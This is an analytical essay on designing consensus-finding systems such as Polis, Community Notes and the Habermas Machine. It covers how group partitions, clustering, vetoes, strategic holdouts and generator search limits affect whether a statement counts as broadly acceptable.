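In any partition, at least one group's approval rate must be 70% or lower, because if every group's rate were above 70%, the overall rate would be too. By the same reasoning, a statement with less than 60% approval overall would fail under every partition. But a designer could make even a popular statement fail by putting its opponents in a group of their own, where its approval rate would be zero. This would work with the 30 opponents here, and also for a statement with 99 supporters and one opponent.

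### Why dividing groups further never helps

To refine a partition is to divide some of its groups into subgroups without moving anyone between groups. If a designer divides group *G* into subgroups *G*(1) to *G*(*m*), the approval rate of *G* is the average of the subgroups' rates, weighted by size:

*a*(*y*, *G*) = Σ (|*G*(*j*)| / |*G*|) × *a*(*y*, *G*(*j*))

Here |*G*| is the number of people in *G*. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so at least one subgroup has a rate no higher than that of *G*. Refining a partition can therefore reduce the lowest approval rate but never raise it. If no response was acceptable to every group before the refinement, none will be after it.

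For example, suppose the designer divides the party of 40 by age, and 10 of the 20 younger members approve but only 3 of the 20 older ones do. The lowest approval rate then falls from 32.5% to 15%.

At one extreme, everyone belongs to a single group and the test is a plain vote, which the statement passes with 70%. At the other, each person is a separate group and the test requires unanimity.

The rule doesn't determine whether grouping by region or by party will give a lower rate, because neither grouping subdivides the other. But splitting each region by party subdivides both, so the lowest rate among the resulting groups can't be above 32.5%.

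The rule also depends on scoring by the lowest rate. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) point out that one very badly placed group can dominate such a score, and they use the median group to measure how well a selection of statements represents people. But if a system tested for consensus by median approval, dividing a group could create a consensus. In the party example, the median of 95% and 32.5% is about 64%. If the designer splits the larger party into two groups of 30, with 29 and 28 supporters, the median rises to 93%, because the party that objects is now one group of three.

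### Fixed groups, learned groups and a learned axis

Some systems fix the groups in advance. For their dialogue with peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues chose demographic categories that were likely to reflect relevant divisions, added others to check how representative the participants were, and avoided categories detailed enough to threaten anonymity. Hafid and colleagues used five self-described political groups, from very liberal to very conservative. Everyone can see such groups and object to them before the vote. But the designer has to collect sensitive information, and may not think to ask about the division that matters most.

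Community Notes places raters along an axis instead of dividing them into groups, but its designers still have to decide which raters to analyse together and how many axes to use, since raters may split over trust in institutions as well as politics. *Community Notes by X*, a forum post about the program, mentions plans to use separate models for different groups, apparently to deal with differences in geography and language.

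Polis sorts participants into separate groups based on their votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no single right way to find these groups, and suggests that one could instead define them by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements.

### How Polis forms its groups

Polis participants vote on short statements, most of them written by other participants. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software turns these votes into groups. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most people see only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements, with some exceptions.

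The software then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis, which finds the two directions that preserve the most variation in votes. People who voted on few statements land near the middle because averages fill most of their row. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. For example, someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre.

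Next, Polis uses k-means to group people who are close together on the map. K-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. To save computing time, Polis first makes 100 small clusters, then combines them into two, three, four or five groups. It selects the number with the highest silhouette coefficient, which is high when people are close to their own group and far from the others. To keep the display from changing constantly, it switches to a new number only after that number has come out best four times in a row.

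Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, questions each of these steps. Filling gaps attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Principal component analysis was not designed for votes that take only two values. K-means minimizes the total squared distance between people and their group's centre, so it may place some people in a group whose typical member is far from them. Grossi suggests fair clustering methods, which add guarantees about how well the groups represent their members.

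Polis also requires at least two groups, so it will divide a population that has no real division. Suppose people are spread evenly along a line, so that those just either side of any cut have almost the same views, and approval of a statement falls steadily from 100% at one end to 40% at the other. Overall approval is 70%. K-means with two groups cuts the line in the middle, giving approval rates of 85% and 55%, so the statement fails at a 60% threshold. With five groups, the lowest rate is 46%.

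The number of groups is a poor measure of how divided people are. *Mathematical measures of societal polarisation* (2022) gives the example of a population with many clusters, one of which contains 85% of the people. Counting clusters would make this population seem divided, although most people in it agree.

### Gelauff's study of 119 conversations

In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) collected data from 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 that had at least 100 participants and a clear voting period. For 112 of these, Gelauff used the final votes to recompute the number of groups within the range that Polis allows.

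| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 (75%) | 70 (63%) |
| 3 | 20 (18%) | 15 (13%) |
| 4 | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |
| 5 | 3 (3%) | 12 (11%) |

The two numbers matched in 70 conversations. The recomputed number was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Gelauff claims only that the recomputed numbers are different, not that they are better. More groups will often lower the minimum approval rate, though this isn't certain, because k-means may produce three groups that cut across the original two.

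Gelauff could not reproduce the membership of the groups at all. Polis recalculates the groups throughout a conversation, starting each time from the previous axes, group centres and number of groups. The final groups can therefore depend on the order of the votes and on when moderators removed statements, but the exported files contain only the final state. Gelauff also found several bugs in the code. The random starting point was not the cause, since six different starts gave identical groups in 97.8% of cases.

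In principle, two conversations with the same final votes could end with different groups, so the same statement could have every group's approval in one conversation but not in the other. An outsider with the exported files could use the group labels to check the approval rates, but not whether the labels were right.

The organizers also influence the groups, because people can divide only over statements they vote on. They wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation, and moderators rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted. Polis ignores votes on rejected statements when it forms groups, so removing every statement on a subject could remove a division from the map. In conversations where participants kept adding statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available, so most of that person's row consisted of averages.

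Gelauff recommends that organizers run their own analysis after a conversation ends. They could also report whether each supposed consensus holds with two, three, four and five groups.

These problems also affect research that reuses the groups. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) took two groups from each of its Polis datasets and scored each statement by the lower of the two groups' approval rates. More ambiguous statements did not tend to score higher. This is some evidence against the worry that bridging favours vague statements, but the scores might have been different with other groups.

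### Which groups should have a veto

Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus*, the documentation for a tool similar to Polis, explains that the tool weights groups equally whatever their size, so that smaller groups also have a voice. This protects minorities, but it gives each member of a small group much more power than a member of a large one. If a population of 1,000 includes one group of ten, five people in that group can block a statement that the other 995 approve.

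A small sample from a group can also fall below the approval threshold by chance. Suppose a system samples ten people from each of five large groups, and true approval is 70% in all of them. Each sample has a 15% chance of falling below a 60% threshold, and there is a 56% chance that at least one will. With 100 people from each group, that chance drops to about 6%. A system that checks approval in many small samples will therefore often report an impasse that doesn't exist.

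A minimum group size would reduce both problems, but it could also exclude the people with the most at stake. If a dam would flood one village, its residents may be a tiny share of the region's population and still have the best claim to a veto. A better rule might require a minimum sample from every group and count a small group separately only if the decision affects it much more than others. Someone would then have to judge who is most affected, because clustering methods can't determine that from votes alone.

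If an extreme group would reject every possible response on a subject, giving it a veto makes the search for consensus pointless. But a group that rejects every candidate response may have good reasons, and excluding it for rejecting them would make the test for consensus circular, because only groups that accept a response would be counted. Whether a group counts should therefore not depend on how it votes on the candidates.

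The reverse error is to group together the people who reject a candidate and then treat their rejection as evidence of a division. Polis can do this to some extent, because votes on a statement help form the groups that judge it. One statement among hundreds has little influence, but several similar ones in a short conversation could have more. A system could avoid this by forming the groups from votes on other statements.

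Using an axis instead of groups doesn't remove the veto either. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated the Community Notes algorithm and found that if 5–20% of raters acted strategically, they could suppress helpful notes of their choice.

### Whether to set groups for each topic

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) notes that the groups that matter in a discussion of New York City's budget differ from those in a discussion of a basketball game. A fixed division between left and right may miss the real dispute in either case. If tenants and landlords disagree about a housing rule, and each party is half tenants and half landlords, both parties may approve a statement that most landlords reject.

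Setting groups for each topic would catch this, but it gives whoever sets them more freedom to choose the result. In the opening example, someone who had seen the votes could get a consensus by grouping people by region or an impasse by grouping them by party. The designer should publish the groups, or the rule for finding them, before voting starts. Reporting the result for several reasonable groupings would also let readers see whether it depends on one of them.

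Another option, examined in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* (Endriss, 2026), is to split people in two in many ways and average the difference between the two sides' scores for a proposal. If every split counts equally, few proposals will look divisive. Random halves of the 100 people in the opening example would usually have approval rates within ten points of each other, since most random splits cut across the parties.

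An earlier measure that Endriss discusses uses only splits based on people's own rankings. To judge a proposal, it compares the people who prefer that proposal to a second one with those who don't, then repeats this for every other proposal. This takes far less computing, but Endriss observes that choosing these splits may seem somewhat arbitrary. Averaging over several splits instead of using one still requires choosing which splits to include.

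### Protecting every coalition

A system could instead protect every possible group above a certain size. For a single statement, this is the same as requiring a larger majority. Suppose a share *p* of the population approves, and protected groups are those with at least a share *s* of the people. In the worst case, all the opponents are in one group of the minimum size, where approval is 1 − (1 − *p*)/*s*. Every protected group therefore reaches the threshold *t* only if

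*p* ≥ 1 − *s*(1 − *t*)

To guarantee at least 60% approval within every group that contains at least 40% of the people, a response needs 84% approval overall, which was also Twitter's original rule. The required overall approval rises to 92% if groups of 20% are protected, and to 96% if groups of 10% are.

This gives organizers a simple check they can run without reproducing any clusters. A statement with 92% approval passes under every partition whose groups each contain at least a fifth of the people, while one with 70% approval fails even under some divisions into equal halves. But using this check to decide what to publish would block many statements because of hypothetical groups, such as people with nothing in common except that they disagree with one sentence.

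Justified representation, an idea from voting theory, protects only coalitions whose members agree on something. If a system selects *k* statements for *n* people, then in every coalition of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same statement, at least one member must approve at least one selected statement.

Revel and colleagues illustrate this with six users, three red and three blue, and three comments to select. Ranking by approval across the two colours selects comments that only one red and one blue user approve. The other two red users agree on a comment, as do the other two blue users, but neither pair gets a comment it approves. Justified representation would give each pair one, because two of the six users are enough to qualify for one of the three comments.

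This method needs no demographic labels, and the coalitions it protects change with the topic, but someone must still choose how large a coalition has to be to qualify. *Computational Complexity of Strong and Average Justified Representation* (2026) notes that some researchers use a quota of about *n*/(*k* + 1) instead of *n*/*k*. With 100 people (*n*) and four statements (*k*), that lowers the required size from 25 to about 20. The basic guarantee is also weak, because satisfying one member of a coalition is enough to meet it. Under stronger versions, the members of a coalition that is large enough to deserve two statements, and agrees on two, must approve at least two of the selected statements on average.

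Hafid and colleagues compared these methods using statements about protests from representative samples of Americans. On the two most controversial questions, methods based on justified representation generally left fewer people with no statement they approved of than bridging did, especially when very few statements were selected. Bridging was better at finding a statement that all five political groups approved of, which is what it aims to do. The pattern was the same in data from an online citizens' assembly in the UK. Unlike the American data, the British data included no predicted votes, so prediction errors probably don't explain the result.

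Justified representation is much less useful to a chatbot that gives one answer. When *k* is 1, a coalition qualifies only if it includes the whole population, so the condition protects no minority. The proportional veto core can apply to a single response, because it lets each coalition block a share of the options proportional to its size.

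## Why groups may withhold approval on purpose

A group may reject a response because it dislikes the response or because it hopes to get a better one by refusing. If a system requires every group's approval, each group can veto a response for either reason. A holdout is a group that withholds approval from a response it finds acceptable to gain something.

Suppose a response is worth 1 to a group, a rewrite that favours the group is worth 3, and the default outcome is worth 0. If the group refuses and has a chance *p* of getting the rewrite, it can expect 3*p* on average, so refusing pays if *p* is above one-third. For a response worth *v*, a rewrite worth *w* and a default worth *d*, refusing pays if

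*p* > (*v* − *d*) / (*w* − *d*)

The more a group likes the default, the less it risks by refusing. If the default is worth 0.5, the group does better by refusing when the chance of a rewrite is above 20%. If the default is worth 0.9, the chance only has to be above about 5%. If it is worth 2, the group does better by refusing even with no chance of a rewrite. Such a group prefers the default to the response, so it is not a holdout, but it is in the best position to demand changes. On Community Notes, the default is no note, which suits people who agree with the post.

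Several groups may make this calculation at once. Suppose two groups each get 1 if both accept and 0 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets its rewrite, which is worth 3 to it and 0.5 to the other group. In the only equilibrium where both groups behave alike, each refuses 80% of the time, and neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Both refuse 64% of the time, and the system then issues nothing. Each group averages 0.6, although both could have had 1 by accepting the original response.

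### The theory of unanimity

In a 1962 chapter, now on Econlib as *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that when an agreement would benefit everyone, each participant has a reason to hide how much they want it, to get a larger share of the gains. If the agreement needs everyone's consent, each person's consent is worth as much to the others as the whole agreement. The cost of reaching agreement therefore rises as more people have to consent, probably at an increasing rate. Even if each group independently holds out only 10% of the time, at least one does so 19% of the time with two groups and 65% of the time with ten.

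Buchanan and Tullock thought that rational people would still agree eventually, so the main harm would be wasted time and effort. This is less reassuring for a fact-checking system. Most of a post's views come early, so a group that prefers no note can get what it wants just by delaying the note.

Their argument for unanimity is that it protects people from harmful decisions by others. A community should weigh this protection against the difficulty of reaching agreement. In a sharply divided community, people need more protection but agreement is also harder to reach, so a rule close to unanimity is impractical and people are afraid to accept anything less. Bridging systems mostly serve communities like this.

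A unanimity rule can also lead people to approve things they doubt. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, and that would be evidence of guilt. Suppose 12 jurors start with even odds on guilt, and each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the other 11 vote according to their own evidence and all vote to convict, the odds of guilt are about 4,800 to 1, even after a juror counts her own evidence of innocence. She therefore votes to convict. But if the other jurors reason this way too, their votes are much weaker evidence than she assumed. In the model, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and larger juries may convict more innocent people.

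Experiments with groups of three or six people partly confirmed this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, many participants under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own information, but the model fit the groups' decisions less well. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that the case against unanimity weakens once the model includes mistrials and communication between jurors. The jurors in these models mostly want the same thing, a correct verdict, whereas a holdout wants a different outcome from the other groups. In both cases, though, a vote under unanimity may not reveal what the voter thinks.

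### Hungary's veto in 2026

The European Union requires unanimity on sensitive matters. The Council of the EU's *Unanimity* lists foreign policy, the admission of new members and EU finances among them.

In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion, financed by EU borrowing. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia agreed not to block the loan, provided they bore none of the cost. In January, damage to a pipeline in Ukraine cut off Russian oil to Hungary and Slovakia. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, accused Ukraine of delaying the repairs and blocked the loan until the oil returned. Lucas Schramm, in Verfassungsblog's *A Deal Is a Deal* (2026), calls this blackmail, because Orbán had already accepted the loan and his complaint had nothing to do with its design. LSE EUROPP (2025) describes a longer pattern in which Orbán used vetoes to seek unrelated concessions, particularly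 the release of frozen EU funds.

Hungary lost little by refusing, since the loan was for Ukraine. It is less clear what the veto achieved. Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026) reports that the oil began flowing again on 23 April and that the EU approved the loan the same day. But Orbán had also lost an election by then.

A reader of Schramm's article fairly objected that linking unrelated issues is central to politics. Linking two disputes can benefit both sides, as in the example of the two pies. But Orbán reopened an agreement to demand another concession for consent he had already given. If groups can do this repeatedly, the others have less reason to make concessions in the first place.

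### How few raters can block a note

In the simplified case of the Community Notes formula, a note that everyone finds helpful has an intercept near 0.5. If a fifth of the raters on one side, a tenth of all raters, reject it anyway, the intercept falls to 0.40, the lowest value that passes. A few more rejections would block the note. Under Twitter's original 84% rule, blocking a note took just over 16% of raters.

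Truong and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in simulations that ran X's published code. Each main simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed across notes and raters much as in X's data. The researchers set each note's true helpfulness, so they knew which notes deserved to pass.

Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm generally withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes. In a smaller simulation where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it withheld only 1.3%, which suggests that missing ratings are a large part of the problem.

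The researchers then made some raters deliberately reject helpful notes. When about 12% of raters consistently did this, the algorithm published no helpful notes. When these raters targeted only notes that leaned to one side, blocking them all took about 20% of raters, and notes that leaned the other way passed about as often as before. Between 5% and 19% of raters were enough to block nine in ten of the targeted notes, depending on how polarized all the raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

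X has a filter that discards ratings from people whose ratings match the final status of notes less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, it removed most saboteurs while they were rare. Once saboteurs made up about 12% of raters, they changed the final status of enough notes that their ratings passed the filter.

These percentages may be too low for the real program, because the simulated saboteurs knew which notes were helpful enough to pass. A real faction would have to guess, although it could reject every note on its own side's posts. The simulations also provide no evidence about how often real raters sabotage notes.

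### How raters respond to the rules

Bertani and colleagues compared ratings from the eight months before Twitter adopted bridging with those from the seven months after. They linked two contributors positively if one had consistently rated the other's notes as helpful, and negatively if one had consistently rated them as unhelpful. They then measured how cleanly these links divided people into two opposing camps. On a scale where 1 is a perfect division, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative links rose from 32% to 39%. When the researchers limited the second period to contributors from the first, the score was 0.62 and the negative share 45%, so newcomers don't explain either change.

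Raters therefore seem to have become less partisan but more critical. Perhaps bridging made voting as a bloc less useful for publishing a note, while rejection remained an effective way to stop one. Bertani and colleagues suggest instead that raters became more critical because they had to earn the right to write notes by rating in line with final outcomes, and because rejecting a note takes less work than checking its sources. But *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) dates that requirement to September 2022, the last month of the comparison, so it can explain little of the change. Other changes on the platform may also have contributed.

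The notes themselves may have improved. Independent evaluators scored 80 notes from each period, and the average rose from 15.5 to 28.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. With so few notes, this difference could be due to chance.

Alimohammadi and colleagues studied what happened after the reward system began. A contributor's score rises when their rating matches the note's final status and falls when it doesn't, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. The smaller of the two viewpoint camps shrank from 41.6% of raters to 36.2%, and its members moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their predicted agreement with each note's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters in the minority also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes than other raters did,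 by 7.5 percentage points.

The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity. In their model, a rating is a weighted average of the rater's own opinion and the result she expects. Someone who privately rates a note 0.9 but expects a result of 0.1 would give it 0.5 if she weighted the two equally. If many people do this, a note can fail because they expect it to, even if most of them like it. A few known holdouts could therefore affect the result by more than their own votes.

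The evidence for conformity is suggestive. Established raters changed their behaviour more than new ones did, as one would expect if the rewards were the cause. But Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, just after the system began, and that could also have changed who rated notes and how they rated them.

### Why ratings don't reveal motives

A strategic rejection and a sincere one are both recorded as a 0. A sincere rater could produce any pattern of ratings that a strategic rater could. Someone who rejects every note on her party's posts may be protecting the party or may sincerely find the notes unfair, but the formula would give her the same position on the axis either way. The ratings in the Los Angeles case therefore can't show whether raters believed the fraud claim.

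Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the share of one side's notes that get published. In their simulations, coordinated rejection reduced that share from about 20% to 1%. But the share would also drop if that side's notes got worse. The algorithm's estimate of which side a note favours may also be inaccurate, so a platform would need another way to classify notes.

Evidence from outside the ratings is more useful. Hungary's agreement in December is a good reason to think its later veto was strategic, although the loss of oil had changed its circumstances. A platform could also run an experiment in which it tells a random half of raters that their ratings of certain notes will affect publication, and tells the other half, truthfully, that theirs are only for research. If the first half rejected more notes, strategy would be a likely reason, though people may also be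 less careful when nothing depends on their answers. The platform could then estimate how common strategic rejection is without identifying any individual holdout.

### Making refusal less rewarding

A holdout refuses a response in the hope of a rewrite. If the system commits to a single final vote, no rewrite can follow, so a group gains nothing in that vote by refusing a response it prefers to the default. X's AI note writer, by contrast, tries again when a draft hasn't passed. But a final vote also prevents the system from using honest rejections to improve the response. The system could recover much of this information by asking for objections before the vote, though groups might exaggerate them. If the system learns from ratings, a group might also refuse now to get more favourable drafts later. Even so, a single final vote is probably the remedy with the smallest drawbacks for a system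 that writes its own drafts.

Another option is to limit the veto. Buchanan and Tullock describe a rule in some towns under which 20% of the property owners in an area can block an exception to the zoning rules. A single owner can't block one alone, so an owner who turns down compensation may end up with nothing. Proportional vetoes extend this idea to coalitions of any size. The drawback, as with a minimum group size, is that a small group with a sincere objection loses its protection.

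The Council of the EU already uses a limited veto of this kind for most legislation. A decision needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population, so no single country can block it. In September 2026, 11 governments asked the EU to explore wider use of this rule in foreign policy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. But a general switch would need unanimous approval, so a government that benefits from its veto can block the change.

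The 11 governments also proposed more use of constructive abstention. EUR-Lex's *Abstention, constructive (positive abstention)* explains that a country can abstain from a foreign policy decision without blocking it. The country doesn't have to apply the decision, but accepts that it commits the EU. This helps a country with a real objection that doesn't want to stop the others, but it doesn't solve the problem of a holdout, which has to block the decision to gain anything. The other countries can sometimes go ahead without the holdout, but the result may look less united. Euronews (2026) notes that EU leaders have issued some conclusions in two parts, a general one from all 27 countries and one on Ukraine from 26.

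A system can also give less weight to unreliable raters. If it judges reliability by agreement with the final outcome, it may encourage conformity and punish honest minorities. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how predictable their ratings are once the formula has accounted for their leniency and viewpoint. A dissenter can then keep full influence by being consistent. In a test on past ratings, this reduced the average prediction error by 5.7%. But a partisan who always rates along party lines is also predictable. Under the proposed weights, a rater whose ratings typically differ from the formula's predictions by 0.1 counts nine times as much as one whose ratings differ by 0.3, so the method could give more influence to a disciplined faction than to thoughtful people who are harder to predict. The researchers acknowledge that the method's effect on strategic behaviour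 is a separate question.

Finally, the designers could choose a default that no side likes. In the first example, if the default were worth −1 instead of 0, the group would gain by refusing only if the chance of getting the rewrite were above 50%. The default has to be unattractive to every side, though. If a platform limited the reach of a disputed post until raters approved a note, the post's supporters would have less reason to hold out, but its opponents might prefer the deadlock and start rejecting good notes. Referring the dispute to an arbitrator whose decision neither side can predict might work better. An unpleasant default has two drawbacks even if it is neutral. If no mutually acceptable response exists, everyone gets an outcome that was chosen because it is bad. If one does exist, groups may approve it only to avoid the default, which makes their approval weaker evidence that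 the response is fair.

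## Telling a failed search from an impossible one

Every candidate may fail because of holdouts, because the search missed a response that every group would honestly accept, or because no such response exists. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground, shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart.

### How the Habermas Machine searches

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements meant to express the group's common ground, and another predicted how each participant would rank them.

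According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the system samples 16 drafts and keeps the one that wins a simulated election. It does this four times, and the participants rank the four finalists themselves. They then critique the winner, the system drafts revised statements, and the participants rank those too. One question takes about 15 minutes.

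Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Participants also preferred revised statements to initial ones about two-thirds of the time. Revisions generated with the critiques ranked higher than those generated without them, so the critiques themselves helped.

Most groups stayed divided on the issues. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, so about 61% still had members on both sides. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, opinions on Brexit didn't change. People can endorse a statement that describes both sides fairly and still disagree about Brexit, so these results don't show that the search failed.

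The rankings can't reveal an impasse either, because one of the four finalists always wins, even if everyone dislikes all of them. The simulated election can also discard the only draft that everyone would accept. Suppose three people in a group of five like draft X best but would also accept Y, while the other two accept Y but reject X. X wins three to two, and the software drops Y before anyone sees it. Chooi and colleagues criticize the voting method for letting a slight majority override a minority like this. A system looking for a mutually acceptable response should instead check whether each person would accept a draft.

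Later systems produce candidate statements differently. In *Habermolt* (2026), each participant has an AI agent that can add a candidate if it judges that an important position is missing. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) describes software that searches as it writes, comparing possible continuations a few tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. It scores each continuation by how well it fits the participant it fits least, and favours those with the highest scores.

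They note that choosing one token at a time encourages hedging, because a bland next word is often the only one that suits everybody. Looking further ahead makes it possible to find a contested claim together with the qualification that makes it acceptable. On a measure of how poorly a statement fits the least satisfied participant, their best method averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four complete drafts and 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine. But they used the same language model to guide the search and calculate the scores, and nobody voted on the results. In a separate test, the model's scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings.

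### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a share *q* of everything a generator would write is acceptable to every group. If the system draws *n* drafts independently, the chance that all of them fail is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If more than about 17% of the generator's output would pass, the chance that all 16 drafts fail is below 5%. So if all 16 fail, we can say with 95% confidence that less than about 17% of the output would pass. For *n* drafts, the upper bound on this share is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

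| Drafts that all failed | Upper bound on the share that would pass |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Sixteen failures are weak evidence that no acceptable response exists. A generator that writes an acceptable response once in 100 drafts has an 85% chance of producing none in 16. Ruling out such a generator with 95% confidence takes 299 failures in a row.

The same generator must also produce each draft separately, from the same instructions. A draft that the system revises after criticism doesn't meet this condition, so its failure can't simply be added to the count. The formula still holds if the drafts are similar, but the bound then describes a narrow range of text.

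Even 1,000 failures can't rule out an acceptable response that the generator never produces. If a model always argues for one side, but the groups would accept only a response that presents both sides, *q* is zero even though an acceptable response exists. Chooi and colleagues prove how many drafts and votes a search needs to meet a different standard, based on proportional vetoes. That guarantee also depends on what the generator tends to write.

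### Errors in predictions and thresholds

In a large search, software predicts most of the failures. Suppose it recognizes an acceptable draft 90% of the time for each of five groups, with independent errors. It then recognizes a mutually acceptable draft only 59% of the time. After 1,000 predicted failures, this raises the upper bound from 0.3% to about 0.5%, which is still low. A systematic error is much worse, because if the software wrongly predicts that one group will reject every draft on a subject, running more drafts through it won't reveal the mistake.

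X's AI note writer uses a model to predict which posts could get a published note, and it skips many of the others. Miller and colleagues report that the largest feed of posts offered to AI writers included 73.4% of the posts with a published human-written note. After the model filtered the feed, it included only 55.8% of them, so the model had removed about a quarter of the posts in the feed that had such a note. Skipping posts saves raters' time, but predicting that a note will fail is weak evidence that no note could pass.

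A badly set threshold can also make an acceptable candidate fail. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that the Community Notes formula effectively starts each note with about nine ratings of zero. If a note's real ratings average 0.5 after adjustment for raters' leniency and viewpoint, it needs 36 of them to reach the threshold of 0.40.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 unresolved notes that met the other main conditions for publication and missed only this threshold. Of these, 33.7% would pass if they received enough further ratings of the same quality. Later raters might be less favourable, but many notes don't get the later ratings that would settle this. Among those in this third old enough to have a complete record, 44.3% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

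Laprevotte also tested a different rule on past notes. It publishes a note if the evidence from raters on both sides is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. The rule added 35,945 notes, and a separate sample of raters graded them about as highly as the notes that only X's rule published. This is good evidence that X's threshold blocks many acceptable notes.

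### What would prove impossibility

A proof of impossibility can cover responses that nobody has written. It needs only one condition from each of a few groups, provided that no response can meet all of those conditions. In the simplest case, group 1 accepts only responses that assert a claim, and group 2 rejects every response that asserts it:

A(1) ⊆ { *y* : *y* asserts the claim }

A(2) ⊆ { *y* : *y* does not assert the claim }

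The two sets on the right share no members, so the acceptance sets can't share any either. The researcher doesn't need to know what else the groups want.

If two groups only reject each other's positions, a response that takes neither position may satisfy both. Satisfying both is impossible only if at least one group also insists that the response take a position.

Sometimes the contradiction appears only when three groups' conditions are combined. Suppose one group accepts only a policy with a deadline, another accepts a deadline only if there is a fine for missing it, and a third rejects any fine. Any two of these groups could agree on a policy, but no policy is acceptable to all three. If seven more groups join the search, these three conditions still rule out a consensus. Helly's theorem limits how many groups one has to check at a time when acceptance sets are convex, but conditions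 like these have no such limit.

Members of a group rarely all insist on the same condition. Whether those who do can block a response depends on the approval threshold *t*, as it did for the settlers who rejected every deal that gave up land. A condition binds the group only if more than 1 − *t* of its members insist on it. For example, if the threshold is 60%, more than 40% must insist.

Survey error can undermine an impossibility proof, even if the logic is valid, because the conditions are estimates. Suppose a response needs approval from 60% of a group, so a condition binds the group only if more than 40% of members insist on it. If 45 of 100 sampled members insist, the true share could plausibly be 35%, which is too low. With the same percentage in a sample of 400, the lower end of the 95% range is just above 40%.

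### How to find out what groups require

A researcher can start by asking people what would have to change before they accepted a rejected draft, then turn the common answers into precise conditions. To test these conditions, the researcher can show each group pairs of drafts that differ only in the disputed element. If enough members of a group approve a draft that violates their supposed condition, the condition is wrong, and the proof that no draft could satisfy every group fails.

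People may sincerely overstate what they require. When Baron and Leshner asked people for counterexamples, absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34%. A drop of that size would be enough to stop the refusals from blocking agreement at a 60% threshold. Interviewers should therefore ask people to imagine exceptions, and show them the best draft the other side can offer.

Groups may also use the same word differently, as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders did with "justification" of the 7 October attack. A proof that no response was acceptable to both groups would have been wrong if it rested on the assumption that explaining the attack meant justifying it.

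Requirements can also change during a discussion. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a 1997 study in which software suggested better deals based on preferences that people had stated before negotiating. Participants reported that the suggestions were unattractive because their preferences had since shifted. Of 14 pairs that had reached an inefficient deal, six reopened it and only three improved it. The paper proposes having a language model interview each party after the first agreement. A researcher trying to prove that no acceptable response exists should ask the groups about their requirements again after they have seen several drafts.

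A holdout may invent a condition to get a better offer, and an interview may not reveal this. A proof of impossibility therefore shows only that no response can meet the stated conditions. Finding no contradiction among those conditions doesn't prove that an acceptable response exists, because the researcher may have missed a condition.

### A sequence of tests

Before concluding that the groups can't agree, a system's operators can run a series of tests, starting with those that cost least.

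| Test | What success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Rescore existing votes with other reasonable thresholds and partitions | The counting rule caused the failure |
| Collect real votes on the best drafts that failed | Predictions were wrong, or there were too few votes |
| Try other models and prompts | The first generator was too narrow |
| Ask people to write drafts, including members of the group that keeps refusing | The language models had missed an acceptable response |
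| Elicit each group's conditions and look for a contradiction | No response can pass while those conditions hold |

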